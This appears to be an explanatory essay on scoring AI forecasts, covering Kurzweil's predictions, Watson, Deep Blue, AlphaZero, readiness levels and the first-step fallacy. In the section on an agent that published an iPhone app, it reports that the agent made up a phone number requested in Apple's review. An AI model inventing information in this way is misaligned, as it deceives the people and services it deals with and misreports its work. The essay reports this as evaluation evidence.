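| Cables only have to be on their way out (Kurzweil) | Correct |
| Most of the prediction has to be right (Armstrong) | Weakly true |
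| Every part has to be right (a LessWrong reader) | False |
| Each of the five devices counts separately (another reader) | One clearly right, one clearly wrong, three mostly wrong |
| The prediction has until 2022 to come true (Luu) | Still false |

Kurzweil defended the prediction by saying he had never claimed cables would be gone by 2009. That is a fair reading of the prediction's first sentence, but the second sentence is about what the devices use, and most still used wires. The reader who counted devices credited him only for microphones. A third reader disputed that too, because most desktop microphones were still part of wired headsets.

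A forecaster's score can depend as much on how the scorer divides the text as on what happened. Scorers have counted 63, 108, 147 and 172 predictions in Kurzweil's description of 2009, depending on who counted and when. Dividing a prediction usually helps the forecaster, because the correct part then counts even if the rest is wrong. One of the nine volunteers gave the example of Kurzweil's claim that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. This is false as a single prediction but half right when split in two, because the volunteer had to mark the second part true even though it said only that local roads would stay as they were.

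Rennie made a similar complaint in IEEE Spectrum before any of the volunteers started. He wrote that Kurzweil repeatedly combined clearly correct statements with others that were "somewhat off". For example, Kurzweil was right that portable computers would become much lighter and thinner, but in the same passage he also predicted that they would be in rings and earrings.

Dividing the text into separate predictions also makes a record look better tested than it is. One reader of the 2009 results pointed out that a forecaster's predictions about the speed of laptop chips, supercomputers and various programs will probably all be right or wrong together. A hundred such predictions may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent ones.

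Lateness matters less than Kurzweil's defenders suggest. Kurzweil argued that he had made his predictions by decade, and that critics had called them absurd, not just a few years early. He noted that no translating telephone was on sale in June 2009, but by December several smartphone apps did the job. He had also expected a supercomputer performing 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one that would start work in 2012. Cases like these seem to deserve partial credit, but they account for only 12 of his 147 predictions, and without them his score for 2009 would still be 78 percent. The nine volunteers gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, and still scored them at 42 percent.

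The 2019 volunteers had no such allowance. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told them that a prediction had to be true in 2019 and that they should ignore the effects of COVID-19. The stricter timing may explain some of the drop from 42 to 24 percent. Under these instructions, Kurzweil also got no credit for predicting that most teaching would be remote, which the pandemic briefly made true a few months later. That seems right, because schools closed for a reason unrelated to his argument.

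Both groups of volunteers were told to give full credit for obvious predictions. Under the 2019 rules, "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Rennie thought obviousness was a serious problem with Kurzweil's record. Online services already had many users when Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of information, a prediction his admirers often praise. The French government began giving out free terminals for its Minitel service in 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. In the United States, about 40 online services had a total of 750,000 customers.

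Armstrong left obviousness out because it is hard to judge in hindsight, when people tend to think that anyone could have seen an event coming. The best solution would be to compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other people expected in 1999. One LessWrong reader, who bought the book in high school when it came out, remembered noting in the margins which predictions seemed right and offered to look for the copy. A few hundred copies with notes like these would make a better test than any of the scores in the table.

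Most of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and everyone else's comes from how he interprets his own words. Armstrong found that Kurzweil resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favor. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In 2010 he rated this essentially correct by imagining someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset and a printer, and counting each processor core as a separate computer. He also insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, but Rennie cited a forecast from a 2008 market survey that they would make up about 25 percent of the memory market, and 6 percent of the rest, by 2015.

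The volunteers had weaknesses too. They came mostly from LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future, and Luu doubts that votes from such a crowd mean much. Some probably marked predictions false because they had never heard of the relevant product. The reader who gave Kurzweil one or two out of ten admitted nearly doing this with one prediction, before a link from Armstrong showed that the technology existed. Still, nobody other than Kurzweil has scored his 2009 predictions at much more than half right. The best available estimate is probably that about 40 percent were right, with two years' grace and no deduction for easy ones. That is a respectable record for predictions made ten years ahead, many of them quite specific.

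### Which predictions came true

Five of the 105 statements were rated false by every 2019 assessor who judged them. All five concerned virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images, a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch, and virtual encounters that people would often prefer even when a real partner was nearby. The two statements with the best average ratings were about society. One was that there would still be an underclass. The other was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue, with databases recording almost everything people did. The privacy prediction was a good one to make in 1999, but neither statement came from a chart of computing power.

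Kurzweil did fairly well at predicting how much computing people would have, but worse at predicting what the hardware would be made of. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. Luu conceded that this was technically true, but declined to score it because Kurzweil had not said what kind of calculation he meant. Kurzweil's own later figures show that by 2020 the fall in the price of computing was well behind his schedule. He also expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the usual material for computer circuits by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon in 2020.

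Kurzweil's software predictions were better, though often late. A LessWrong reader who reviewed them in early 2020 thought that speech recognition, live captions for deaf people and translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation had arrived only in the previous few years. The reader argued that nobody extending the trends in 1990s speech and translation software would have expected them. Luu judged that by 2019 computers making their own art and music had not come close to what Kurzweil described. A few years later, anyone could get a picture or a song by typing a request.

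His most important prediction about AI for 2019 was probably that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. (Genetic algorithms improve a program by a process resembling natural selection.) Neural networks were in wide use by then and have driven most of the progress in AI since, but genetic algorithms remained a specialty. Luu therefore marked the prediction false, because it said "and". That is correct under a strict rule, but a reader who relied on Luu's total would miss that the part about neural networks came true.

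Predictions about daily life were largely wrong. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most text by 2009, and even he gave himself only partial credit. He expected students to use computers weighing less than a pound, mostly by voice and stylus, while software did the teaching and teachers looked after motivation and well-being. He also expected cars to drive themselves on intelligent highways. In several cases the technology existed in some form, but people had reasons not to switch. Typing is quiet and easy to correct, for example, and most companies preferred to meet in person until 2020, although online meetings had been possible for years.

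Kurzweil's medical predictions were also weak. He expected robotic leg braces to let paraplegics walk in the early 2000s, but Luu found that they were still not in meaningful use in 2022. Kurzweil hedged on cancer. His formal prediction in the book was only that a new class of drugs, which cut off a tumor's blood supply, would help reduce the disease. In a later chapter, a fictional woman from the future tells him that this was an understatement and that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he had not been willing to predict that.

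This pattern makes sense because he forecasts from a chart of how cheap computing will become. The chart helps estimate what engineers will be able to build, but not whether people will want it or whether a drug that looks promising in the laboratory will work in patients.

### Other forecasters

Luu scored Kurzweil in a larger survey of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of the others, only Patrick Dixon did better, with 10 percent for his 1998 book *Futurewise*. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent for the portion of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, although Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists and thought this would make his predictions more reliable than other people's. Several futurists were too vague to score, or wrote mainly about dates still far off.

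One of Dixon's mistakes shows how a correct trend can lead to a wrong forecast. He saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that by 2005 people would have many of them at home. Lines did get cheaper, but Dixon failed to notice that mobile phones and digital technology, which he also expected to spread, would leave people with little use for extra lines.

For comparison, Luu looked at a few people whose predictions had seemed good. The programmer Steve Yegge, who worked at Amazon and then Google, got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Microsoft's leaders gave too few dates for their predictions to be scored, but in internal memos from the 1990s they anticipated that the web browser would become a more important software platform than any operating system. Luu concludes that detailed knowledge of a subject produces better predictions than applying a single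 big idea to everything. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because Luu chose the good forecasters from memory, knowing how things had turned out, and Yegge mostly wrote about the next five to ten years in his own industry.

The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record, with 23 wins from 23 public bets. He waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, so he is usually betting that nothing dramatic will happen. He has needed some luck, though. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and Britain left at the end of that month. His record is good evidence of judgment, but he could not have predicted the web or the smartphone with this method.

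The same problem arises when comparing Kurzweil with a sceptic. On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every January 1 for 32 years. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year and that others would happen no earlier than a certain year. Brooks (2020) explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he colors a prediction green if he was exactly right, red if he was provably wrong and too pessimistic, and blue if he was too optimistic.

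A "no earlier than" prediction is safe as long as the event doesn't happen, so a sceptic can get many predictions marked green by choosing distant dates. Brooks seems to have recognized this, as he wrote that he might start to color such a prediction light blue if the event still had not happened years after its date. His system also has an advantage over Kurzweil's, because the list and the review dates are fixed and he can't quietly drop the failures. None of his predictions had turned blue by the 2020 review, though only two of the 32 years had passed. Brooks (2021) wrote that people had accused him of pessimism, but he saw himself as a realist. He admitted to one "hot headed" prediction in the table on AI and machine learning, made partly to go against what most people expected.

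### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on it. The money, with interest, will go to a foundation of the winner's choice. Unlike the predictions in his books, this one has rules that he negotiated in advance with an opponent.

The rules are strict. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, spending two hours on each. One candidate is the computer and the other three are people trying to show that they are human, but the judges don't know which is the computer. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer has to do at least as well as two of the three people.

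Published experiments have used much easier conditions. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of character, participants chose it as the human 73 percent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. If the standard is a short conversation with an ordinary judge, Kurzweil's forecast came true about four years early.

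A two-hour interview gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new or look for inconsistencies in its life story. A modern model also has to hide how much it knows and how fast it can write. Companies have little commercial reason to train a model to do this, since their customers want a quick, well-informed assistant. A system could therefore be able to pass for some time before anyone prepared it for the test. With three years to go, Kurzweil looks much more likely to win than he did in 2010, when Rennie reported that AI researchers and neuroscientists thought his timetable highly unrealistic.

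Under the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, a computer that passes the Turing test after the deadline doesn't count. In a film Kurzweil was making in 2010, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepted that Kapor would win the money in that case, but thought his own view of the future would still have been "essentially correct".

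## What a demonstration shows about the technology inside it

Scoring old forecasts shows how often a forecaster was right, but not whether a particular machine was a good reason for a forecast. That depends partly on how the machine works. Goertzel thought Watson was a polished version of a known technique. Readers can check this in IBM's technical overview, which came out a few months before the match and describes the design in detail.

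### How Watson answered a clue

Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues, according to Ferrucci and colleagues, because clues cover so many subjects in such varied wording. For the rest, the program made hundreds of guesses and tested them against text. One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

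The program first analyzed the clue's grammar and found the word that the answer would replace, in this case "He". Many clues also name the type of answer, such as a city or a novel, but this one shows only that the answer is male. The program then ran several kinds of search over its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and collected several hundred candidate names and titles from the results, nearly all of them wrong. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. If the right answer was missing from the list, the later steps could not recover it.

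Next, some quick tests cut the list to about 100. For each remaining candidate, the program ran another search for passages containing that candidate and words from the clue. One passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence, each in a different way. One counted the words that the passage shared with the clue, and another checked for long matching sequences, such as the date. Both gave Ford nearly the same score as Nixon, because the sentence contains both names. A third compared who did what to whom. It matched Nixon to the person receiving the pardon, which put Nixon ahead.

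Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check ruled out Thoreau, who lived in the nineteenth century. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, plain text search favored Bolivia because newspapers had often reported a border dispute between Chile and Bolivia. The geographical evidence favored Argentina, the correct answer.

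Finally, the program merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and turned each candidate's scores into a single confidence figure. A statistical model, not a programmer, determined how much a matching date should count relative to popularity in the news, by learning from past clues with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only when its best candidate's confidence was above a threshold. *Watson’s Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports from a talk by Ferrucci that this threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind.

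Ferrucci also explained the Toronto error. Watson's top three answers were Toronto at 14 percent confidence, Chicago at 11 percent and Omaha at 10 percent. On an ordinary clue it would not have buzzed in, but every player has to answer in Final Jeopardy.

Watson could rank a Canadian city first because it treated the category, "U.S. Cities", as one more piece of evidence and not as a rule. The team had tried strict rules earlier. In the category "Months of the Year", Watson kept giving answers that weren't months, so Ferrucci told the team to allow only the twelve months. Watson then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar because Ramadan wasn't on the list.

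People have little trouble with either category, since they can tell from the clue how literally to take the heading. Watson had only what it had learned from earlier clues, where categories were often a poor guide. It also seems not to have combined the two halves of the clue. O'Hare is named after a wartime pilot and Midway after a battle, and someone who remembers both facts is close to certain of Chicago, but Watson's confidence in that answer was only 11 percent. The confidence estimate still worked well, because it correctly marked Toronto as unlikely to be right.

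### Four years of engineering

IBM started with a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which a four-person team had developed over six years. PIQUANT was among the best systems in the evaluations run by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which used simpler questions and gave each system a week to answer 500 of them. After four weeks of adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, the team tried it on 500 clues, and it got 13 percent right.

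Gianchandani gives the figure as 14 percent, for what Ferrucci called the 2007 IBM system. This is probably the same system, measured on different clues or at a slightly different time. The discrepancy is smaller than the sampling error in any case:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{500}} \approx 0.015$$

So a test on 500 clues has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Combining known techniques was hard. The researchers spent many months programming published algorithms into the old system, with little effect on its score, and found that results from the literature were difficult to reproduce outside their original setting. By the end of 2007 they had replaced almost everything, including the basic design, and had moved from private offices into one room. The new design, called DeepQA, let them add a component and see how it changed the whole system's performance. In three years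 they ran more than 5,500 experiments, which averaged about 2,000 processor hours each and would together have taken a single processor over 1,200 years.

By the end of 2008, Watson could attempt 70 percent of the clues and get about 70 percent of those right. By 2010 it was getting about 85 percent right while attempting the same share. The gains had become smaller by then, because the remaining problems were either very hard or so specialized that solving one helped with few other clues. Ferrucci cites a clue about a man who, on hearing that George Mallory's body had been found, said he still thought he was first. To answer "Edmund Hillary," Watson had to connect the clue to Mount Everest, which the clue never mentions.

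The core team had about 20 people and the project took almost four years, so a single quiz took about 70 or 80 person-years of expert work. A separate group worked on speed. In 2008 Watson needed two hours per clue on one processor. By the time of the match it ran on more than 2,800 processor cores and averaged three seconds, which is 2,400 times faster. The extra processors are enough to explain nearly all of the improvement. The speedup was a considerable feat of engineering, but it is little evidence that the program had become better at language.

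The clues that IBM and the producers excluded also show what the system lacked. It would have needed another component to identify a B-52 bomber from a photograph. For categories that the host explains aloud, it would have had to take on an unfamiliar task from a description, which is close to the definition of general ability. In one such category, contestants saw a word made of two postal abbreviations and had to name the states, so "Vain" meant Virginia and Indiana.

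Goertzel was therefore mostly right about the component techniques. Ferrucci and colleagues themselves describe most of the language analysis as well understood. But "not new" slightly understates the work. Several of Watson's components beat the best published results on standard tests when the team measured them separately, and the method for combining so many components had no ready-made equivalent.

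### Will it work on the next task?

Watson and Deep Blue both had high engineering maturity, meaning their builders had refined known techniques until they worked very well within set limits. A forecaster also needs to know how much of the machine would be useful for a different task. If the builders would have to start again, the demonstration is mainly evidence about the task they chose.

Deep Blue's builders would have had to replace nearly all of it to make it do anything other than play chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe a machine with 480 custom chess chips, which searched about 126 million positions a second on average during the longer searches of the 1997 match. To judge a position, the chips looked for roughly 8,000 patterns and added up their values, most of which the team had set by hand. For example, a rook's value depended on whether pawns blocked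 its path up the board and how near the center it stood. Grandmasters helped compile a book of about 4,000 opening positions, and a database of 700,000 games nudged the machine toward moves that strong players favored.

The team improved Deep Blue in the same way. After the machine lost to Kasparov in 1996, they more than doubled the number of chips and increased the number of patterns from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to fix specific weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. This was enough to win the rematch by 3.5 points to 2.5. The new patterns were specific to chess and would not have helped a machine play Go or make medical diagnoses.

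Watson's design carried over better. In 2008 the team tried DeepQA on TREC questions, and it got about 35 percent right without any changes. The researchers then spent a few weeks adding components from PIQUANT and another older system, and retrained the model that weighs the scores. Accuracy rose above 60 percent, although neither older system had reached 50 percent on its own. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, accuracy rose from 51 to 67 percent. This is decent evidence that Watson's design could do more than play *Jeopardy!*, but *Jeopardy!* and TREC both asked for short factual answers that somebody had already written down, so the experiment shows only that the design could be adapted to a similar task.

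### AlphaGo's learning method

AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016. Like Deep Blue, it was built by a large technology company to beat a famous player at a board game, but it differed in an important way: how it judged positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that Go is so subtle that nobody had managed to write rules of thumb good enough for a strong program, so the program had to learn how to judge them.

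*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) reports that AlphaGo first learned which moves were plausible from games between human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to wins. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play without the human games. In 2017 DeepMind generalized the method again to create AlphaZero.

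Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the whole learning rule in one line. A neural network takes a position and produces two outputs: $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each possible move, and $v$, the expected result of the game. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

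$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the program's move probabilities after searching ahead. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second penalizes differences between the network's initial move probabilities and those from the search, so the network gradually learns to predict moves that it previously needed the search to find. The third discourages very large parameters, and $c$ sets how strongly. The formula doesn't refer to Go, so someone who knows the rules of another board game can use it unchanged.

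DeepMind did this for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with almost identical settings. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won 90 games and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. It examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, because its network directed the search to promising moves. The transfer needed little human work but a lot of computing, including 5,000 specialized chips to generate the practice games.

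AlphaZero is a general method for producing special-purpose systems, not a general-purpose model. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that played chess could not play Go. The method also requires a task where a program can easily try things out and get a clear result, such as a game with fixed rules.

The later systems that stayed closest to AlphaGo tend to work on problems where a computer can check the results. Hassabis calls AlphaProof its most direct descendant. AlphaProof combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove mathematical statements, and a computer can check a formal proof as reliably as a win at Go. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve looks for better algorithms, which a computer can run and measure. Hassabis runs DeepMind and was marking the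 match's tenth anniversary, so he may somewhat overstate AlphaGo's influence on later systems. He also counts the protein program AlphaFold 2 as a descendant, though it learned from known protein structures rather than by playing against itself.

The March 2016 match gave outsiders much less evidence that the method would carry over to other games than AlphaZero's results did the following year. The program that beat Lee had learned from human games, and its training made use of the symmetry of Go, where a position is equivalent when rotated or reflected. Chess doesn't have this symmetry. After the match, a trend-spotter could only have guessed that the method would work without these aids.

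### Watson's goal by another route

Computers now answer questions in everyday English far better than Watson did, but by a different method. A model such as GPT-4 is a single neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to make its answers useful. Its builders did not write one component to identify the type of answer and another to rule out Thoreau. Current models can also follow a rule that someone has just explained, as in the "Vain" clue.

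Some of the ideas behind Watson held up very well. According to Gianchandani, Ferrucci's team studied the clues and concluded that the system should learn from ordinary text, because large hand-built models of a subject would be too brittle, and that it should use many processors at once. Both are true of language models. The team also believed that no single algorithm would be enough and that progress would come from combining many different ones. They were wrong about where the field was going, though their conclusion was sensible in 2007, when nobody had a network or a computer large enough to suggest otherwise.

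Newer systems still use versions of some parts of Watson's pipeline. Many chatbots search for relevant documents before they answer, much as Watson did, and developers often have a model produce several answers and then choose among them. Language models are still weak at deciding when not to answer, which Watson did rather well.

Someone watching the match could have correctly predicted that computers would soon answer all sorts of questions in plain English, but wrongly expected to get there by adding more scorers to DeepQA. Kurzweil's forecast was mostly about what computers would be able to do, not how, so it held up when the technique changed. Goertzel was right that Watson's techniques would not lead to much else, but this did not mean the goal was distant. The slowing gains of 2010 showed that DeepQA was running out of easy improvements, and had little bearing on what a different method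 could do.

### Readiness and generality

Technology readiness levels are a standard engineering scale for how developed a technology is. NASA introduced them for planning space projects, and the European Commission later adapted them. They run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real use. Levels 1 to 4 cover laboratory work, levels 5 and 6 cover tests in realistic conditions, and levels 7 to 9 cover the real environment.

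An AI system can reach a higher readiness level by doing a narrower task. A robot vacuum cleaner is at level 9 because it only has to clean floors. A robot that could also pick things up, clean underneath and put them back, with children and pets around, would be at a much lower level. *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) therefore plots readiness against generality. It divides each technology into versions of increasing generality and marks the highest readiness anyone had reached with each version. A panel of specialists checked the results. The curves usually slope downward. A steep drop suggests that the next version needs new research, while a flat curve at medium readiness suggests that the obstacles are things like safety or ease of use.

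The table rates the systems discussed above. The ratings for the later Watson products and for AlphaGo's type of learning come from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. The other three are rough estimates based on the same definitions.

| System | What it had to handle | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Chess under match conditions | 7 to 9 |
| Watson, 2011 | *Jeopardy!* clues supplied as text | 7 to 9 |
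| Later Watson products | One field at a time, with changing and uncertain knowledge (level 2 of 3 for expert systems) | 5 to 9 |
| AlphaGo's type of learning | One domain, with many examples to learn from (level 1 of 3 for learning by demonstration) | 9 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Three board games, given only the rules | About 6 |

The ranges for Deep Blue and the 2011 Watson reflect an ambiguity about their purpose. If it was to win one match, both systems proved themselves in real use and belong at 9, but if it was to provide something people could use regularly, they were prototypes at 7. As a tool for answering factual questions in general, the 2011 Watson had only its laboratory tests on TREC, which would put it at about 4. *RAIL* (2026), a proposal for automatically classifying AI work by readiness, treats a readiness level as meaningless until someone has fixed the scope of the task. Under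 its rules, a new system also doesn't inherit the readiness of its components, so a medical assistant containing parts of a champion quiz machine would need its own rating.

The generality levels are not comparable across technologies. AlphaGo's type of learning is at level 1 on one scale and the later Watson products are at level 2 on another, so the Watson products aren't necessarily more general.

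Like forecasts based on a single machine, the charts can miss an ability that arrives through a different technology. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave expert systems with broad knowledge and common sense a readiness of 1, and thought they still needed fundamental research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of the same year, and before long many millions of people were using language models, which had very broad knowledge but were not expert systems. The steep drop on the chart was still accurate for expert systems, which never gained that breadth.

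### Questions to ask of a demonstration

Working out where a system belongs on such a chart requires facts that a public event rarely supplies. Five questions cover most of them:

- How much work did people do for this particular task?
- What did the organizers leave out or make easier?
- How much did people help while the system was running?
- What did it cost, and what did the money pay for?
- How many attempts did the organizers make, and did they choose the best one?

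A demonstration from 2026 answers most of these unusually well. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave the job of publishing an iPhone app to an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer by itself. The agent had to write the app, prepare a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review. It succeeded, and the app became available in the App Store.

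The agent needed very little task-specific work compared with the 70 or 80 person-years spent on Watson. Most of its ability came from a model that other people use for different jobs, so its success is better evidence about similar tasks than Deep Blue's win was. The main simplification was that the researchers asked for a simple app and tested whether the agent could get it published, which is much easier than making an app that people want.

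People stepped in once for a reason that the agent could have avoided, when it lost track of where some login credentials were. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials science, has a useful way to classify such help:

$$H = H_{\mathrm{cap}} + H_{\mathrm{run}}$$

$H_{\mathrm{cap}}$ is help that people give once and build into the system, and $H_{\mathrm{run}}$ is help that every new run needs. A note telling the agent where to find its credentials would move that problem from $H_{\mathrm{run}}$ to $H_{\mathrm{cap}}$. *MatHarness* treats $H_{\mathrm{run}}$ as the true measure of an agent's independence, which is reasonable for someone who plans to repeat the same task many times. But it can badly mislead a forecaster. Watson's $H_{\mathrm{run}}$ was practically zero during the match, and all those years of work were in $H_{\mathrm{cap}}$, but a new kind of task requires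 such work again.

The records also showed that the agent made up the phone number requested in Apple's review process. A simple pass or fail result would have hidden this.

The whole run cost about $1,000, but 97.5 percent of that went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Developing the app cost $25. First attempts often waste money like this. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes agents that translated a textbook into a computer-checkable form for $430,000, before any savings from reusing stored text. Around half of the text the agents read went to agents whose work nobody resumed after a restart. The cost of a first demonstration is therefore a poor guide to what the same result will cost a year later, which is usually less.

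The number of attempts is where the app demonstration is weakest as evidence. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a company could show the public only that success. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given budget where possible, and they acknowledge that a single success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They also recommend dry runs, which are good practice but make the final run more likely to go well, so they should count as attempts too.

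*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) handles this better because it reports all five of its runs. In each run, an agent produced a draft research paper within the time limit, and the logs contain no research advice from people. An agent that finished half of its attempts would finish all five about 3 percent of the time, so the finishing rate is probably well above half. However, finishing a paper is a much lower standard than making a discovery.

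One success was enough for Kapoor and colleagues' more limited purpose, which was to get early warning of what agents might soon do on a large scale. An agent that can publish an app for $25 of development work could be used to flood the App Store with spam. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it.

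## Why one success need not be a step toward general ability

The app demonstration was a useful warning about spam because a spammer only needs an agent to repeat the same job many times. Forecasting general ability from one success requires the much bigger assumption that whatever let the machine do this task will, with more work, let it do most others. Critics of AI have attacked this assumption since about 1960. They call it the first-step fallacy, which means treating early success as evidence that continuing the same approach will reach the final goal.

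### Trees, hills and the moon

The name comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who in 1951 became the first full-time researcher in machine translation. A public demonstration in 1954 raised hopes for the field, but by 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. One of his examples was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are, so they take "pen" to mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel saw no way for a program with a dictionary and a grammar to do the same, however many easier sentences it translated correctly.

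The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early and persistent critic of AI, adopted the term. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his definition of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI since their first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. She also repeats an analogy from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. In 2012 Dreyfus argued similarly that climbing a hill gives no reason to expect to reach the sky by carrying on.

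In both images the climber does get higher, and a chart of height against time would look encouraging. The ratings of chess programs rose in the same way for four decades, but the result, Deep Blue, could only play chess. The ratings accurately measured skill at chess, but not progress toward any other ability.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the fallacy more widely than Bar-Hillel, who was worried about whether translation programs would reach their own goal. She criticizes the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that a success in any one area brings the whole field closer to general AI. Her examples include IBM's description of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems" and a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence".

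The argument she criticizes has three premises:

1. The system succeeded at a task that seems to require intelligence.
2. The methods behind this success lead to general ability if people keep improving them.
3. Nothing will stop the improvement before it gets there.

The argument from one success to general ability depends almost entirely on the claim that the methods behind the success lead there. People seldom dispute the success itself, and continued improvement matters only if it goes in the right direction. Dreyfus complained that calling a success a "first step" assumes this claim without defending it, because the phrase already implies a successful last step. Chess shows that the argument can fail even when the success is real and improvement continues. Programs kept improving long after 1997, and the best are now far stronger than any person, but getting better at chess never enabled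 them to do anything else.

A correct answer also doesn't show which method produced it. A machine with general ability could learn chess, but a machine can also play chess without it, just as a tourist can read a French menu without speaking French. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes an extreme case, a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With unlimited practice data, this program could play any video game well, even though it can handle almost nothing unfamiliar.

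### Performance and competence

In a 2017 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained that people readily make this mistake because they judge a machine's wider competence from its performance on one task, as they would a person's. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether it is good to eat. A captioning program of the time could produce the same description but could not answer any of these questions.

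Chollet, a French AI researcher who was then at Google, explains why skill at chess is a sign of general ability in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would have worked as well for many other subjects. Deep Blue got its chess knowledge from engineers and grandmasters. In Chollet's view, the intelligence belonged to the people who built the machine, and the program was only the result of their thinking.

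This is also his answer to a common complaint about AI's critics. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer managed something impressive, critics said "that's not thinking". The complaint is sometimes fair, but Deep Blue's victory in 1997 taught people something about chess. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell had listed the abilities that psychologists had found in human chess players, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers expected that a champion program would need them too. Deep Blue won without most of them, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess was a poorer test of intelligence than it had seemed.

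### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet proposed measuring the ability to learn new skills instead of the skills themselves. He defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns its experience and prior knowledge into new skills, at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} q_C\,\frac{D_{T,C}}{K_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

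The average is over all tasks $T$ in a chosen range. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and $\omega_T$ is how much that skill is worth. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that get the system to that level, each with probability $q_C$. In the fraction, $K_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E_{T,C}$ is the relevant new information it received in training. If two systems reach the same skill under otherwise equal conditions, but one needed four times as much knowledge and experience combined, that system scores a quarter as much on the task.

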